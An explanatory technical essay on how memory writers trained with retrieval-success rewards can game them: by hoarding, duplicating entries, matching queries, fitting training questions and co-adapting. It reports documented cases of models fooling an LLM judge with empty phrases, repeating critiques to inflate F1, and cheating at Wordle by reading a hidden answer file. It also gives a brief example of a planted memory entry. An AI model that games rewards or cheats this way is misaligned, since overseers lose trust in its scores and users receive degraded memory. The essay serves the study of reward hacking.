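# Gaming retrieval-success rewards for language model memory writes

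## How a language model is trained to write memory

A language model can use only the text in its context window, the limited amount of input it can read at once. A chatbot that read a user's new address in March cannot use it in June unless a program puts the address back into the prompt. Developers therefore attach a persistent store of text notes to the model. After a conversation, a model adds, corrects or deletes notes, and when a new message arrives, a search program fetches the few that look relevant. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and warns that one bad write can spoil what the agent reads long afterwards.

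In many such systems, a general-purpose model writes the notes, guided by a long prompt. Since 2025, several groups have trained the writing itself with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. For memory, the model usually earns a reward when the system uses its notes to answer later questions correctly, so nobody has to label each note as good or bad. But the score measures only the answers, and the notes may be bloated, repetitive, out of date or wrong in places that no question tests. A model may then earn more reward without keeping a better memory. How that can happen depends on the steps between writing a note and receiving the reward.

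### From a chat to a score

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) uses an example from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations between two people. Andrew mentions that he has adopted a dog named Buddy, and in a later session he mentions another dog, Scout.

The memory writer is the model that reads these sessions and decides what to add, change or delete in a memory bank, a persistent store of short text records called entries. When the session about Scout ends, the writer reads the new information together with the existing entries that look related and edits the bank, but it has received no reward yet.

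Later, the system receives the question "How many dogs has Andrew adopted?" The retriever, a search component, ranks the entries by how well they match the question and passes only the k highest-ranked ones (the top-k) to the reader. The reader, usually a separate language model, uses the question and those entries to write an answer. The judge, which may be another model or a simple matching rule, compares that answer with a reference answer ("2 dogs") and returns a score. The training program then gives the score to the writer as its reward.

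*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a setup in which the reader receives the question and the retrieved entries but never the reference answer. The judge receives the question, the reader's answer, the reference answer and a grading scheme, but never the entries. Both are frozen, meaning that their weights stay fixed while the writer trains, so any change in the score should come from a change in the memory bank.

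Because of this separation, no step in computing the reward checks the memory bank as a whole. The retriever passes a few entries to the reader, and the judge evaluates only the reader's answer. Memory accuracy, meaning how far the entries are true to their source, up to date and complete on what matters, therefore affects the reward only where a question happens to test it.

### How the retriever ranks entries

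Most retrievers rely on embeddings. A small neural network turns each entry and the question into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The retriever then ranks entries by how close their vectors are to the question's vector, commonly using the cosine of the angle between them. An entry that reads "Andrew has a new pet called Scout" can rank high for a question about dogs even though it doesn't contain the word "dog".

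The older method is keyword search, and its standard formula is BM25. For a question q and an entry e it adds up a contribution from every question word t that occurs in the entry:

score(q, e) = Σ idf(t) · f(t, e) · (a + 1) / [ f(t, e) + a · (1 − b + b · length(e) / average length) ]

Here f(t, e) counts how often the word occurs in the entry, idf(t) is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the bank, and a and b are constants. Rare words shared by the query and the entry raise the score most, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and a long entry scores lower than a short one with the same matches. According to Du, embedding search remains the default in agent memory, and developers often add BM25 and filters for attributes such as date.

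Both methods measure how closely an entry resembles a question, not whether the entry is true. Because only k entries are retrieved, whether an entry is among them depends on its own wording and on the other entries in the bank.

### How the score changes the writer

Most of the recent work on memory writing uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its central idea is to compare several attempts at the same task. The writer receives one input and produces a group of G different outputs. Each output i leads to its own version of the bank and its own reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each:

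A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits the size of each step so that the model doesn't change too abruptly. Suppose the writer makes four attempts at the Scout session and only one leads to the correct answer, "2 dogs". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead.

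If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the writer learns nothing from the example. Fei and colleagues note that this happens often when the group of attempts is small and the judge marks each one only right or wrong.

A conversation also produces many memory writes but few questions, so training has to divide the credit for each answer among many writes. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes an advantage from the final answer's reward and applies it equally to every earlier memory update. *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) also gives every write in the sequence the same score for correct answers, although other reward terms vary from write to write. Fei and colleagues object that this rewards irrelevant writes that appear alongside useful ones and penalizes good writes that appear alongside mistakes. Their method splits the conversation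 into chunks of about ten turns and compares eight attempts separately at each chunk, so the same attempt can be rewarded for one chunk and penalized for another. They have not yet tested this against a coarser comparison, so only their argument supports its benefit.

With or without that refinement, the update does not depend on why an output scored well. It reinforces an entry that helped because it happened to repeat the question's wording just as much as one that helped because it was accurate.

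### Memory-R1, the plain case

For each new piece of information that a language model extracts from the dialogue, the Memory-R1 writer (Yan and colleagues call it the Memory Manager) chooses whether to add an entry, update an existing one, delete one, or do nothing. It also produces any new text the operation needs.

Before training, the writer treated the news of a new dog, Scout, as a contradiction. It deleted two entries about the old dog, Buddy, and added one about Scout. After training, it made a single update, and the resulting entry mentions both dogs.

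The reward in this stage is 1 if the reader's answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The reader, called the Answer Agent, stays frozen. In a separate stage, Yan and colleagues hold the writer fixed and train the reader with the same reward. For each question, the retriever supplies 60 entries, 30 for each speaker, and the reader learns to pick out the useful ones before answering.

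The training set contains only 152 of LoCoMo's questions, with another 81 used for validation and 1,307 for testing. Each training example for the writer combines one turn of dialogue, a temporary memory bank that GPT-4o-mini builds from the preceding turns (24 in the paper's text, 50 in its pseudocode), and the questions linked to that turn. The writer never sees the questions, but it trains only on turns that contain information needed to answer a question.

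The full system, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model and trained with GRPO, beat Mem0 on the test questions. Mem0 is a widely used memory system whose writer relies on prompting alone. A judging model marked 62.74% of the full system's answers correct, compared with 45.68% of Mem0's. On F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, the full system scored 45.02 and Mem0 scored 30.41.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the writer. With an untrained reader, the judged score was 47.82%, barely above Mem0, so better reading may account for much of the difference. Fei and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. A variant trained only to imitate memory operations and answers generated by GPT-5, without reinforcement learning, reached 58.76%, which leaves about four points to attribute to the reward.

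*DeltaMem* (2026), a later system for training memory management, adds the caveat that both of Memory-R1's models trained directly on LoCoMo, the benchmark that supplies the headline figures. Yan and colleagues also tested the trained system on two other benchmarks without further training. On LongMemEval, which tests recall across many chat sessions, the judged score of the Llama version rose from 44.2% to 55.4% with GRPO. With a Qwen model and PPO, it fell from 53.2% to 47.4%, even though F1 rose by almost five points. A gain in one measure can therefore accompany a loss in the other, which matters when either is used as a reward.

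One of the paper's success stories shows a similar problem in what the model writes. Joanna is allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur, and now mentions turtles and cockroaches. The untrained writer deleted three entries and lost the fact that she is fond of turtles. The trained writer kept that fact and updated the allergy entry to say that she is allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches", then listed turtles and cockroaches again in the same entry. The result is clearly better for answering questions, but the allergy entry is redundant and slightly false, since a cockroach is not a reptile. A single hand-picked example cannot show how common such flaws are, and nothing suggests that the reward caused this one. But a question about Joanna's allergies would probably still be answered correctly from that entry, and the writer would then receive its full reward.

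### What the reward pays for

Exact match on a later answer is only one possible reward. Training in this field rewards three outcomes, often in combination, each further removed from the memory entry than the last.

**Retrieval.** The training program can reward the writer when the right material reaches the top-k results, whatever the reader then does with it. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a writer that builds a graph of linked facts, using questions whose supporting source passages are known in advance. Part of the reward is recall, the share of those supporting passages that the retrieval step returns. Another part is precision, the share of returned passages that are supporting ones. If a question has three supporting passages and the top five results contain two of them, recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/5. Other terms reward answers. *CMI-Mem* (2026) uses a looser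 form of retrieval reward. Several agents each write one type of memory, and the training program tracks which type the system retrieves most often while answering and weights the agents' rewards accordingly. These rewards give quick and frequent feedback, but they also give full credit to an entry that ranks high and then misleads the reader.

**A correct answer.** Memory-R1 and Mem-α pay for this, and a correct answer is harder to obtain from a useless entry. Still, readers know things on their own. Yu and colleagues discarded about half of their candidate training questions because a Qwen model could answer them with no document in view, and a memory would have earned credit for nothing. A different precaution is to pay for the difference that an entry makes. In *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026), the reward for writing a fact is

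r(write) = EM(written) − EM(discarded) − λ

where EM is the exact-match score on later questions and λ a small charge for storage. With λ at 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, a fact that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 0.9. A fact that changes no answer costs 0.1. The reward therefore depends on contribution, though it still depends on which questions someone chose to ask.

**Success at a later task.** Some memories help an agent complete a task, such as doing long research or operating a phone. *SAM* (2026) trains the memory model on the final task reward and keeps the agent that uses the memory frozen. Because that reward is only distantly connected to any single write, *SAM* adds a second term, for which GPT-5.4 grades the recalled material from 0 to 10 against references produced by a committee of models. *STAMP* (2026) covers agents that operate mobile apps in virtual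 environments. The information to be remembered is planted in these environments, so a judge can score the agent's notes directly against a known reference. This score is added to the reward for finishing the task.

The term "retrieval-success reward" covers both rewards for retrieval and rewards for correct answers, because both depend on whether the writer's entries are retrieved for a later query or help to answer it.

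### Whether the writer knows the question

Writing memory is a very different task when the model already has the question. MemAgent keeps the question in its context window while it reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). After each chunk, it overwrites a single memory of at most 1,024 tokens. At the end, the same model answers from the question and the memory, without a retriever. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) calls this design "memorize while reading".

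In an example from Yu and colleagues, MemAgent is asked in which New York city the director of the film "Big Stone Gap" is based. The first chunk doesn't mention the film, but it does mention a music production team based in New York City. MemAgent records the team as possibly useful and notes that the question is still unanswered. Two chunks later it finds the director, Adriana Trigiani, and her home in Greenwich Village, and the memory doesn't change after that. The final notes are excellent for this question but would be almost useless for any other.

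Memory-R1 and Mem-α train a model to write memory without seeing the questions that the memory will be used to answer. In Mem-α, the model goes through the chunks in order, inserting, updating and deleting entries, and the questions come only after the last chunk. A fixed BM25 retriever and a frozen reader then produce the answers. To choose what to keep, the model has to predict what will be asked, and it learns to do this from the training questions.

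The difference between the two jobs may explain why MemAgent scored so differently in two tests. In its own paper, MemAgent correctly answered between 71% and 84% of questions on long documents assembled from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require two facts. When Wang and colleagues ran it as a baseline for Mem-α, they gave it a description of the task, let it read everything and only then asked the questions. On HotpotQA it scored 0.14, against 0.83 for Mem-α. They attribute the low score to MemAgent's single-paragraph memory. Asking the questions after the reading is at least as plausible a cause, but the two tests also differ in other ways, and no experiment separates the explanations.

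A persistent assistant is in the blind writer's position. Its user has not yet thought of the question.

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation makes it easier to compare writers. All of its numbers are invented, and they describe no real system.

Twenty chats contain 40 durable facts, meaning facts that would still matter weeks later. Ten questions follow, each needing a different one of these facts. The retriever returns the five best entries (k = 5). For simplicity, the reader answers correctly exactly when the needed entry is among those five, and the judge makes no mistakes. The writer's reward is the share of the ten questions that the reader answers correctly.

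A selective writer stores 20 of the 40 facts, one entry for each. Its choices are better than chance, which would cover five questions on average; it covers seven. When an entry exists for a question, the retriever places it in the top five with probability 0.95, and in the remaining cases similar entries crowd it out. The expected reward is

(7 / 10) × 0.95 = 0.665

The three uncovered questions account for 0.30 of the missing 0.335, and the retriever accounts for the other 0.035. Covering an eighth question would add 0.095. The other 13 entries in the bank answer none of the ten questions. If five of them were false, the expected reward would still be 0.665, as long as those five ranked no higher than before.

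## What counts as gaming the reward

A memory writer games its reward when a change in its writing raises the reward without raising memory accuracy. Researchers call the broader problem, where a system scores well on the stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted, specification gaming or reward hacking. The selective writer with five false entries is careless, but it isn't gaming, because those entries leave its reward unchanged at 0.665.

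The definition compares two versions of one writer, usually the model before and after a period of training, on the same conversations and with the same frozen retriever, reader and judge. The result can depend on the period chosen. If a model improves in both reward and accuracy for a thousand steps and then only in reward for the next thousand, comparing the first and last versions would show gains in both and miss the change halfway through.

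The definition also needs a measure of accuracy that does not come from the training questions. If "complete on what matters" meant complete on whatever the questions ask, reward and accuracy would differ mainly when the retriever, reader or judge made a mistake. Somebody has to list the durable facts beforehand, as in the invented example, which has 40.

A related task gives some idea of how often a right answer can come from bad notes. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two responses to a prompt, write a critique and then pick the better response. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the models' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a set of human-rated pairs, and looked for cases in which a model picked correctly but wrote a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude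 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open model. Such mismatches were very rare on mathematics problems. They explain that a choice between two responses is easy to get right by luck, whereas a mathematical answer is not. Questions about memory usually have free-form answers, which are hard to guess, but the reader may need only one good entry to answer correctly, even if the rest of the bank is wrong.

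### Truth, currency and coverage

An entry is true to its source if the conversation supports what it states. A bank is current if it gives the latest version of every fact that has changed and doesn't present an older version as still valid. Coverage is the share of durable facts that the bank records at all.

Improving one of these can worsen another. When Memory-R1's untrained writer deleted the entry about Buddy, the remaining entries were true but covered less. The trained writer's notes on Joanna kept their coverage but became less accurate. A writer that only adds entries will keep "Maya lives in Leeds" next to "Maya lives in York". Both are true to their source and nothing is missing, but the retriever may pass the old address to the reader. Deleting the Leeds entry fixes that, but then the system can no longer answer where Maya lived before.

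A change that raises the reward but none of the three parts is gaming, however a developer weighs the parts. When one part rises and another falls, whether the change is gaming depends on the weights, and a developer who picks them after seeing the trained bank can justify almost any result. Reporting the parts separately is better than reporting a single average, which would hide the tradeoff.

Coverage is the easiest part to turn into a number. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) describes a model that scores individual memory operations, and its training starts from source references: each note points back to the passages it came from. If E* is the set of passages that hold the needed evidence, and Src(W_t) is the set of passages to which the notes at step t point, the missing evidence is

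E_miss(t) = E* \ Src(W_t)

that is, the needed passages that no note cites. For the question about Andrew's dogs, E* contains the message about Buddy and the message about Scout. A bank with only a Scout entry leaves the Buddy message in the missing set, and an entry that cites both messages empties it. So would an entry that cited both and stated that Andrew has three dogs, because the formula checks the citation and not the sentence. A bank can therefore reach full coverage on this measure and still be false.

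### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of how a score can come apart from its purpose. They call any rule for choosing actions a policy, and a way of writing memory is one. The true reward measures what the designers want. The proxy is the reward that training uses. Write J₁(π) for the average total that policy π earns under reward 1, and J₂(π) for its total under reward 2. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

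J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that a move from π to π′ improves one score and worsens the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In the invented example, let accuracy be the share of the 40 durable facts for which the bank holds a true and current entry. Writer A stores 20 true entries, seven of which each answer one of the ten questions, so its reward is (7/10) × 0.95 = 0.665 and its accuracy is 20/40 = 0.50. Writer B also stores 20 entries. Eight answer questions, two more are true, and ten are false but don't bear on any of the questions, so its reward is (8/10) × 0.95 = 0.76 and its accuracy is 10/40 = 0.25. Training on the reward favours B even though its bank is half as accurate.

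Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how a proxy can go wrong by leaving something out. Suppose that the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth 2 to the owner.

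If 40 facts matter equally and the reward never tests two of them, a memory bank that holds one tested fact outscores a bank that holds only the two untested ones, even though the second bank stores more of the facts that matter. This conflict disappears if the questions are drawn at random from all 40 facts and the writer cannot tell which will come up, because its expected reward then rises with the number of these facts it stores. Coverage is therefore at risk when the training questions leave out whole kinds of fact, and adding more questions of the kinds already tested does not remove that risk.

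Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy with no such gaps is almost impossible to find when policies can choose at random, as language models do when they sample text. In the simplest version of the argument, suppose that two rewards never disagree and that neither is constant. Take a policy that is best under both and a policy that is worst under both, and mix them by following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy π earns as much as this mixture at some value of λ, say 0.6 under reward 1 and 0.8 under reward 2. The mixture at λ = 0.7 then beats π under reward 1 and loses to π under reward 2, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards never disagree. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The result holds even if one considers only policies that score close to the maximum.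 For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Nearly every retrieval-success reward is hackable by this standard, so a developer learns little from the label about any particular one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of proxy and true rewards as hackable even when the policy with the better true reward is so strange that training would never reach it. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, citing experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five.

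Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, want a definition that applies only to reasonable proxies and sets a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their answer. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does:

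J_true(π_best on proxy) < J_true(π_reference)

A natural reference for a memory writer is the same model with a prompt and no further training. If writer A is that reference and training on the proxy ends at B, the reward is hackable, because accuracy has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. A writer that reached a reward of 0.76 with accuracy still at 0.50 would not meet this condition but would be gaming the reward in the sense defined above. That wider sense is useful because extra copies of an entry, or wording tuned to the retriever, can raise the score while leaving every fact intact, and a developer would then mistake the rise for better memory.

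### No intent required

A model can game or hack a reward without planning to, though both words suggest a plan. Under GRPO, a behaviour becomes more common once the model has produced it a few times by chance and earned a reward for it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates the number of rewarded bad answers from how often the model already produces a certain kind of worthless answer and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A loophole that the model never finds therefore has no effect, however large the reward. In one setting, about 4% of the model's answers are of that kind and the judge accepts about one in ten of them, which yields about one rewarded bad answer per training step, or about 300 over 300 steps. That is the scale at which the model exploited another judge that the researchers had deliberately made exploitable. For a different judge and two other kinds of answer,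 the estimate stayed below 0.17 per step, or about 50 in 300 steps, and the researchers did not think that judge worth training against.

This makes the model's habits before training important. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to read whole books through a small context window, writing notes for itself before the window filled up. Before this training, the model tended to write identical notes back to back, and only about 6% of its attempts contained notes that met the researchers' basic rules. Their reward did not cause the repetition, but a reward that happened to favour repeated notes would have reinforced it from the first step.

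For the same reason, the test for gaming is whether reward and accuracy diverge. Searching the model's written reasoning for scheming is a poor test.

### A cost missing from the reward

The clearest case of overproduction comes from the critique-writing models of Wang, Wang and colleagues. They added a reward for similarity to human critiques. At first they measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critiques also make. Writing another critique can raise recall but cannot lower it, so the model learned to write far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

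They also tried F1, which penalizes surplus points because it combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one. But late in long training runs, the model began to repeat the same critiques. Its responses became excessively long, the reward for critiques rose, and the reward for picking the better response fell.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how repetition could increase the reward under F1. The main version of Wang, Wang and colleagues' method gives the critique reward only when F1 exceeds 0.5. Suppose that the human made four points and the model makes six, two of which match. Precision is 2/6, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.40, so the critique gets no reward. If the model instead writes each matching point three times, a comparison that counts the repeats finds six matches among ten points. Precision rises to 0.60, recall stays at 0.50 and F1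 reaches 0.55, so the critique gets the full reward without any new ideas. To address this, they told the model that compares the critiques to check first for repeated arguments.

They describe this in two short paragraphs of an appendix, without counts or curves, which is enough to establish that both behaviours occurred but not how strong they were. The evidence concerns critiques rather than memories, but the same incentive applies. If a memory writer is rewarded for recall of the supporting passages, adding an entry can raise its reward and won't lower it, unless the reward also includes precision or a penalty for storage.

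### A trivial policy that already scores well

A query rewriter turns a user's question into a version that a search system handles better. Wang and colleagues at the electronics company OPPO and Tsinghua University trained one called SAGE, which is unrelated to the graph-building memory writer of the same name. Their basic reward is NDCG@10, a score that rises as the relevant documents move towards the top of the first ten results. When they reproduced earlier rewriting methods, the models drifted towards copying the user's question word for word.

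The copying is unsurprising given the scores. On HotpotQA, the original questions scored 0.663, and rewrites by the untrained model (Qwen3-4B) scored 0.637. Copying therefore improved that model's score immediately, and most of its early attempts at new wording would have lowered its reward. Wang and colleagues add that many retrievers were trained on these benchmarks and perform worse even when a question is sensibly reworded.

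Their comparison of remedies suggests that copying had a weaker effect than the word implies. With a prompt that told the model to keep the question unless it found something better, the trained model still changed 51% of the questions and scored 0.671. A prompt that encouraged rewriting raised the share to 95% and the score to 0.694. Adding a small fixed penalty for verbatim copies raised the share to 99.8%, but the score fell to 0.692. The drop is tiny, but it fits their explanation that the user's own wording is sometimes the best available, which makes a copy the right output. Copying counts as gaming only when the model defaults to it and stops trying rewrites that would serve the user better.

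For a memory writer, the comparable policy is to store the dialogue unchanged. Raw turns contain the names and rare words that later questions tend to repeat, so a keyword retriever finds them easily. A writer that starts with this policy may have to go through a period of lower rewards before it learns to select and combine facts. This prediction follows from how the reward works; Wang and colleagues did not train a memory writer.

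### An evaluator fooled by surface features

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution. The model in training ended up writing only an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", in responses of fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept marking these as correct. The researchers then found that strong judging models sometimes accept even a single colon. Giving the judge a reference answer, as memory systems also do, did not prevent the failure.

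Zhang and colleagues saw frequent hacking of the judge in early experiments with MEMENTO, the closest observation to gaming by a trained memory writer. They now screen each answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before the judge grades it, and they measure final accuracy with a different judge. But the model hacked the judge through its answers, which it could do because in MEMENTO one model writes both the notes and the answer. Where a frozen reader writes the answer, the memory writer can't reach the judge directly, but it could still influence the answer through the entries. An entry such as "Andrew has one or two dogs" might lead the reader to hedge, and a lenient judge might accept the hedge.

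The writer's text is input to the retriever, so the writer could game the reward by exploiting the retriever's biases. If the writer also grades its own entries, it could game the reward by inflating the grades.

### Two learners and a private convention

Suppose the writer and the reader train together on the same score. The writer happens to shorten "Andrew has adopted two dogs" to "A: d2", and in some attempts the reader happens to interpret it correctly. Both then receive a positive advantage, so both become more likely to repeat what they did. After enough rounds, the pair could have a shorthand that works perfectly between them but that a different reader, or the user inspecting the memory, would not understand.

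This is an inference from the reward, not an observation. The closest support is Fei and colleagues' objection that joint training can make better reading look like better memory. They designed their writer to work inside several existing memory systems, and they contrast it with MemAgent, whose memory format is part of the trained model, so nobody can simply move its writer to another system. A private convention could therefore go unnoticed, but this does not show that one exists.

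### Useful indexing

Some changes are good even though they raise the reward without changing any of the three parts of accuracy. Suppose a bank with a keyword retriever contains the entry "Andrew has a new pet called Scout". The question "How many dogs has Andrew adopted?" shares only Andrew's name with the entry. If the writer adds "dog, adopted" to the entry, the retriever is more likely to find it. The bank states nothing new except that the pet is a dog, and the reward rises because a true fact has become easier to find.

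The definition therefore needs an exception for useful index terms. These describe the fact, so they should also help with new or reworded questions about it and with another retriever. If the writer attaches "How many dogs has Andrew adopted?" to an entry about his job, the gain depends on that expected question, and the entry displaces something relevant. To test whether the exception applies, evaluators can change the questions, the retriever, the reader and the judge. A gain that vanishes under any of these changes is gaming, while one that survives them all probably reflects a more useful memory.

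### Credit for being present

An entry can also earn credit by turning up when something else succeeds. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call this the memory-reward trap. They study agents that store records of past attempts at tasks and keep a running value Q for each record, while the language model itself stays frozen. After a task, the system updates every record that the retriever supplied:

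Q_new = Q_old + α (r − Q_old)

Here r is the reward for the task and α is the learning rate. Records with a higher Q rank higher next time.

The trap arises because all the records retrieved for a task share its reward. Let v₁ be the average reward with a given record present and v₀ the average without it, with everything else held fixed. The record's true contribution is θ = v₁ − v₀. Let μ be the average reward when the retriever chose the record. The record is in the trap if θ ≤ 0 but μ > v₀.

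With invented numbers, suppose that the agent succeeds 60% of the time without the record and 55% of the time with it. The record does slight harm. But the retriever usually picks it together with an excellent one, and on those occasions the agent succeeds 80% of the time. With Yang and colleagues' settings for one benchmark, a starting value of 0.5 and α = 0.3, the expected first update is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.50) = +0.09. More data does not correct the mistake. If Q is a plain average over n retrievals and σ² is the variance of the reward, they show that its expected squared error as an estimate of θ is

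(μ − θ)² + σ²/n

and only the term σ²/n shrinks as the record appears more often. The average settles ever more firmly at 0.80, while the contribution remains −0.05.

They tested the trap by letting agents work through a set of operating-system tasks for ten rounds and spoiling 10% of the records from the first round. Each spoiled record kept its title, so the retriever could still find it, but lost its action or lesson. They compared three methods. MemRL keeps a value for every record, and a variant adds UCB, a standard bonus for trying options with little history. RoMeRL keeps at most four records per task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the failure that has proved most valuable, and the latest failure. New records replace old ones in these four slots.

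| Method | Success in round 10 | Average upward updates to spoiled records | Spoiled share of the pool at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with UCB | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

Encouraging exploration nearly doubled the undeserved credit. Its effect on success is much less certain, because the two MemRL versions differ by 0.8 points and the figures have no error ranges. RoMeRL also beat MemRL on the same benchmark without spoiled records, by 82.4% to 80.8%, so handling the trap better can explain only part of its lead. The fall from 10% to about 1% in MemRL could come from dilution alone if the pool grew by a similar amount each round, so it doesn't show that the system recognised bad records. The spoiled records actually spread a little, because retrieving one led MemRL to store another with the same empty action.

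None of this is gaming yet, because the experimenters planted the empty records and no writer learned to produce them. But if the same shared credit trained a writer, as it does in Mem-α, the writer would become more likely to produce entries that merely accompany success. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RoMeRL still relies on the outcome of the whole task, so it does not fully determine which record deserves credit.

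### Planted entries and remembered cheats

An outsider can put a false entry into the memory bank without any training. For example, an agent might read "This user always buys from Northgate Supplies" on a web page while shopping, and its memory writer might record the sentence. If the entry attributes the statement to the page, it even reports its source accurately. The attacker may also have phrased the sentence to match likely questions, which would make the entry look exactly like one from a writer that had learned to write for the retriever. This is not gaming, because the attacker chose the words and an untrained writer would probably have stored the same sentence. The remedy is to control which sources the writer accepts, whereas gaming requires a change to the reward.

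A memory can also be an accurate record of how to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid shortcuts in text games. In one experiment, models played the word-guessing game Wordle with access to a mock file system. A hidden file held the answer, and a program flagged any attempt to read it. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games, with all earlier games of the series still in context. They often needed several games to find the file, but once a model had read it, it almost always cheated again. Two other models did not cheat in this configuration.

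Roth and colleagues call the behaviour addictive. A simpler explanation is that a model keeps using the answer once it knows where to find it. The high rate of cheating after a first cheat may also partly reflect differences in how readily the models cheat.

Their models carried the full text of earlier games rather than a memory bank, but a memory entry could have the same effect. "The hidden solution file contains the answer" is true, current and highly relevant to winning. A writer that stores it makes the memory more accurate, and the playing agent is the one gaming the game's reward. If the writer is rewarded for success at later tasks, training will still teach it to keep such entries. Only a check on how the agent completed the task would catch this, because the entry would pass any measure of memory accuracy.

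### Five behaviours in a memory writer

These patterns could take five forms in a memory writer. Hoarding means storing nearly everything because storage carries little or no penalty. Duplication means storing one fact in several identical or reworded entries. Query matching means wording an entry so that it ranks high for expected queries. A writer can also fit its memory to the training questions and neglect other information. Co-adaptation can occur when a writer trains alongside a retriever or reader and the components come to rely on each other's peculiarities. The documented cases in the table all come from related systems, and the case of copied queries is the loosest parallel.

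| Behaviour | Pattern behind it | How the reward could rise | Accuracy most at risk | Documented case of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | A missing cost; a trivial policy that scores well | More questions find an entry, and surplus entries cost nothing | Currency, as old versions stay beside new ones | Surplus critiques in the work of Wang, Wang and colleagues |
| Duplication | A missing cost; an evaluator fooled by surface features | Several copies give one fact several chances to reach the top-k | Coverage, if copies take the place of other facts | Repeated critiques in the same work |
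| Query matching | An evaluator fooled by surface features | The entry ranks high whatever it states | Truth | Empty opening phrases in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* |
| Fitting the training questions | A trivial policy that scores well; no cost for omitting untested facts | Familiar kinds of fact earn nearly the full reward | Coverage | Copied queries in the work of Wang and colleagues on SAGE |
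| Co-adaptation | A private convention between two learners | The reader learns to decode entries that others would misread | Truth, for any other reader | None; Fei and colleagues offer a related argument |

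## Storing nearly everything

A writer that cannot tell which facts later questions will need can store all of them. In the running example, a hoarder turns the same twenty chats into 200 entries. These include all 40 durable facts, so each of the ten questions has an entry that answers it. The other 160 entries record greetings, passing remarks and the assistant's own suggestions, and they compete with the useful ones for the five places in the reader's prompt. The chance that a needed entry gets one of those places falls from 0.95 to 0.80, and the expected reward is

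(10 / 10) × 0.80 = 0.80

The selective writer scored 0.665. The writer that stores nearly everything scored higher, although only a fifth of its entries hold durable facts, because the reward credits answers and does not penalize storage. Fei and colleagues, who trained the Hy-Memory writer at Tencent, identify this as the danger of rewarding recall alone.

Some of the gain is real, because coverage has doubled from the selective writer's 20 durable facts to the hoarder's 40. But the bank is more at risk of being out of date. If ten of the surplus entries are old versions of facts that have since changed, and none of the ten questions is about those facts, the bank contains ten contradictions and the reward is still 0.80.

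### The break-even point

Let c be the share of questions for which a writer has stored an answer, and p the chance that the retriever finds the entry in question. The expected reward is c × p. A hoarder that covers every question has c = 1, so it beats the selective writer whenever its p is above

p* = 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665

Hoarding would stop earning a higher reward only if crowding lowered the hoarder's retrieval chance to at least 30% below the selective writer's. A selective writer with p = 0.95 must cover at least nine of the ten questions to beat a hoarder that scores 0.80, because covering eight would score only 0.76.

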